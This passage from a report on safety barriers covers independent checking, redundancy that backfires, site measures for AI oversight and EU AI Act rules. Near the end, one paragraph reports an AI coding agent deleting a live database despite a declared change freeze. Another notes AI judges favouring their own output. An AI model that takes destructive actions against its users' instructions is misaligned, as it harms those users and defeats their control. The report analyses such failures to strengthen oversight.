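*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that similar commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS, the 737 MAX function that pushed the nose down. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. The same pressure thus weakened the safety analysis, the regulator's review and the pilots' knowledge.

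### Independent checking under IEEE 1012

The standard IEEE 1012 deals with one source of such pressure, the influence of software developers over the people who check their work. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence:

- Technical: the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test and analysis tools.
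- Managerial: a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial: an organisation independent of the developers controls the budget, so nobody can stop an inconvenient test by diverting the money.

Regulations and standards generally require all three for software whose failure could cost lives. The annex also describes weaker arrangements, such as having the developer's own staff do the checking. They may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that led their colleagues to miss it.

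The current edition, published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. NASA uses the same three kinds of independence and funds its checking programme centrally, although individual projects may also pay for services directly. NASA also says that most projects consider ordinary checking sufficient and do not recognise what independence adds.

Ghanem objects that a developer and a checker can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots if both use the same AI model. The 2004 annex partly answers this objection. It lets the two sides share some tools, such as compilers, but the checkers must first test that a shared tool has no errors that could mask errors in the software. A language model they both use is arguably a shared tool. However, the annex exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, and two companies with separate subscriptions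 to one model could argue that their tools are separate.

An auditor would therefore have to ask where the tools came from as well as who owns them. The questions in this table follow Ghanem's list of possible links:

| Question for the developer and the checker | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did their models learn from overlapping data? | Suppliers' disclosures, or marker texts planted in public sources |
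| Do the models descend from the same base model? | Tests of whether they make the same mistakes |
| Did the same supplier train and evaluate them? | Reviews in which the checker does not know which model wrote the work |
| Do they share instructions, document stores or scanning tools? | A review of how each side has set up its system |
| Does any check work without a learned model? | A list of the faults that each conventional tool can find |
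| What does the checker compare the work with? | A review of the requirements by the people who own them |

Suppliers may refuse to disclose their data, so the auditor also needs test results, such as Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio. Ghanem hypothesises that measured overlap predicts joint failures better than suppliers' names do.

The older conditions for independence remain necessary, because a checker that uses an unrelated model is of little use if the developer can cut its budget or withhold its report.

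### When an extra barrier makes things worse

Independent checks and backups are forms of redundancy, and adding more of them can backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned against the most tempting response to the threat of nuclear terrorism, which was to post more guards. He gave three reasons:

- Shared causes: each new guard might be working with the attackers, and one insider can undermine the whole force.
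- Shirked responsibility: guards make less effort because they expect their colleagues to do the work.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take greater risks.

The second reason can be put into numbers. In Sagan's example, as Bunn describes it, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead used a proportional loss of 15% or 5%. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

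| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard makes the force slightly weaker and adding a sixth makes it useless, while under Bunn's, six guards do much better than one. Bunn considered a proportional loss more plausible, since many sites rely on large guard forces. But no public data showed how strong the effect was, and he recommended measuring it in exercises with mock attackers.

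Bunn also gives reasons why extra people may help out of proportion to their number. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. It could also have enough staff to require two people for critical tasks, which limits what an insider can do. When three attackers arrive, one traitor is a serious problem among five defenders but should make little difference among twenty.

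Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied to Sagan that redundancy in his sense has little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons why redundancy can backfire. Shared causes of failure could make the system backfire and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not make it backfire.

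Whether an added barrier helps depends on how many demands it stops and how much it changes the rest of the operation. Suppose a group of terminals has 100 demands a year and its operators miss 10, causing 10 overfills. The terminals then install automatic trips. Managers feel safer and fill the tanks higher, so demands rise to 150. The operators also relax and miss 20% of them, so 30 demands reach the trips.

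The trips must stop more than 20 of these 30 to make the terminals safer than before. If they fail on 10% of them, three overfills remain. All the shirking and risk-taking that Sagan feared has happened, yet there are 70% fewer overfills. If the trips fail on half of the demands, perhaps because the same neglected maintenance affects them and the operators' alarms, 15 overfills remain and the terminals would have been better off without them. In general, the addition reduces harm if

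D′ × p′ × q + H < D × p

D is the number of demands, and p is the share of them that the existing barriers miss. D′ and p′ are the same quantities after the change. The new barrier misses a share q of the demands that reach it and causes H additional accidents, for instance by stopping a process at a dangerous moment.

Sagan's argument therefore fails where the new barrier is effective on the cases that reach it, and where managers do not use up the added safety by running closer to the limit. It also fails where people have little opportunity or reason to leave the work to others. In the experiments on paired checking, people eased off in the simulated control room but not in the blinded search of difficult images. *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model of shirking, adds that reliability need not fall if people can relieve themselves of enough of the burden of monitoring by easing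 off only slightly.

An automatic device performs the same whether or not it works alongside a person, so when AI is the added barrier, only the people may ease off. This makes reduced effort a smaller problem than when another person is added, but testing the AI alone cannot reveal it.

### Measures at a site

A site can start by naming an owner for each barrier who knows how often the barrier fails and what depends on it. Ghanem separates the owner's role from that of the operator who approves individual actions and the supervisor who sets limits for the machine. The owner also has to be independent of the team that builds or runs the AI. Nobody seems to have compared accident rates with and without named owners. The closest evidence is the monitoring experiment in which people did better when they expected feedback on their performance.

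Separate owners can each look after their own barrier and miss a weakness that several have in common. Someone must therefore also answer for the links, using a map such as this one for an imaginary terminal:

| What the barriers depend on | Alarm and operator | Field check | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Yes | No | No |
| Trip's shut-off valve | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance contractor | Yes | No | Yes |
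| Staffing budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that writes procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target for unloading time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A row with more than one "yes" needs a change or less credit in the risk calculation. An equipment diagram would show only the first two rows. After Buncefield, the British regulator found errors in sites' assessments, which shows that analysts need an aid like this, though its effect on accidents is unknown.

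The site can also use the map to see whom to involve when the AI changes. Ghanem would leave retraining or replacing a model to the accountable owner. The owners of the other barriers should ask whether different cases will now reach their barriers, whether people will rely on the AI more, and whether any barrier takes its data or test dates from the AI. They can do this only if the supplier announces its updates, so the contract has to require it to.

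Studies of mammography software and simulated driving have shown that an update can change what the other barriers catch. No comparable study has tested whether a formal review finds such effects in time. The review should also cover staffing changes. Uber removed the second person from its test cars without changing how the software detected pedestrians, so a review of software updates alone would have missed that change.

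Regular practice without the AI may help people keep their skills, but there is no established schedule for it. Studies of bowel examinations have produced conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill at all, and none tested a programme of practice. Ghanem recommends measuring how many planted faults people catch unaided. Asking them how well they are doing is a poor substitute. In one experiment Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

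The measurement needs enough faults to be informative. An operator who normally catches 90% of faults will catch 16 or fewer out of 20 in about one test in eight, just by chance. A site that tests each operator on 20 faults a year should therefore combine results from several people or years before concluding that skill has declined.

To measure how carefully people check while the AI is running, the site has to plant faults in the AI's own output. Ghanem cites a review that found people became less vigilant when automation was consistently reliable and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. This supports planting occasional errors, provided none can reach the real process.

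People also need the authority to stop work and a control that stops it. In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The freeze was only an instruction and did not stop the agent, but a stored copy allowed recovery. The supplier then separated test data from live data, made it easier to undo changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The incident is evidence for relying on physical or technical limits rather than instructions, although one case cannot show how much those limits reduce risk.

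Stopping the AI does not necessarily stop the hazard. If an AI controls the flow into a tank, switching it off might leave the valve open, so the operator needs a separate way to close it. Ghanem recommends timing such stops in drills. For events too fast for human approval, someone can decide in advance which reversible actions the machine may take. Staff must also be able to stop a delivery without being punished for the delay, or this measure too will fail because they are trying to meet the target for unloading time.

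After an incident, investigators need some evidence from outside the system under investigation. If an AI monitors the tank, writes the event log and drafts the report, one misreading can appear in all three. Ghanem cites research in which language models used as judges recognised their own output and rated it more favourably than people did. A site can keep raw sensor readings where the AI cannot change them and have people interview the staff. At Tempe, investigators had in-car video and outside brake tests as well as the driving system's own data. It is unknown how many later accidents such evidence prevents.

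### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is weak protection on its own. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about the bias did not help them notice events that the machine had failed to flag. An overseer could therefore comply with the wording of the act and still be a poor second barrier when the AI misses an event.

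The act requires double verification only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. According to the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. These provisions don't require either person to judge the images before seeing the machine's match.

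Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an updated text of the act, shows that the act requires little beyond oversight. Suppliers may, but need not, use redundancy, including backup plans, to make a system robust. They must have procedures for managing modifications and define their staff's responsibilities. These duties concern the supplier's own system, so they do not require anyone to examine the other barriers at a customer's site.

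Suppliers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be found until two years later.

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the act to delay them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month, the requirements will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

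Some industries will become subject to these requirements through their own laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, while aviation authorities keep their powers. The Commission must also add them to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. Annex I also lists medical devices.

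Rules that demand independence mostly concern barriers in general and do not mention AI. The table compares the two kinds.

| Rules | Human oversight of AI | Independence between barriers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, including AI in medical devices | Required for high-risk systems | Not required; redundancy is optional |
| EU aviation law, 2026 amendment | New rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account | The amendment adds no requirement |
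| EU machinery law, 2026 amendment | The AI Act's requirements will become part of it | The amendment adds no requirement |
| US nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth | Not addressed | Several independent layers |
| Norwegian petroleum rule on barriers | Not addressed, though people count as part of a barrier | "Sufficient independence" where more than one barrier is necessary |

The aviation and machinery rows describe only what the amendment changed, and both industries have other safety rules. IEC 61511's requirements on dependent failures also apply to process plants.

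If the operator who already responds to the high-level alarm also oversees an AI in the control room, the plant may satisfy an oversight rule but weaken its case that its barriers are independent. Though this operator is the obvious choice, layer of protection analysis, applied strictly, would count them only once, so the appointment adds no barrier. During an overfill, the operator would have to work out whether the AI was wrong and close the valve at the same time.
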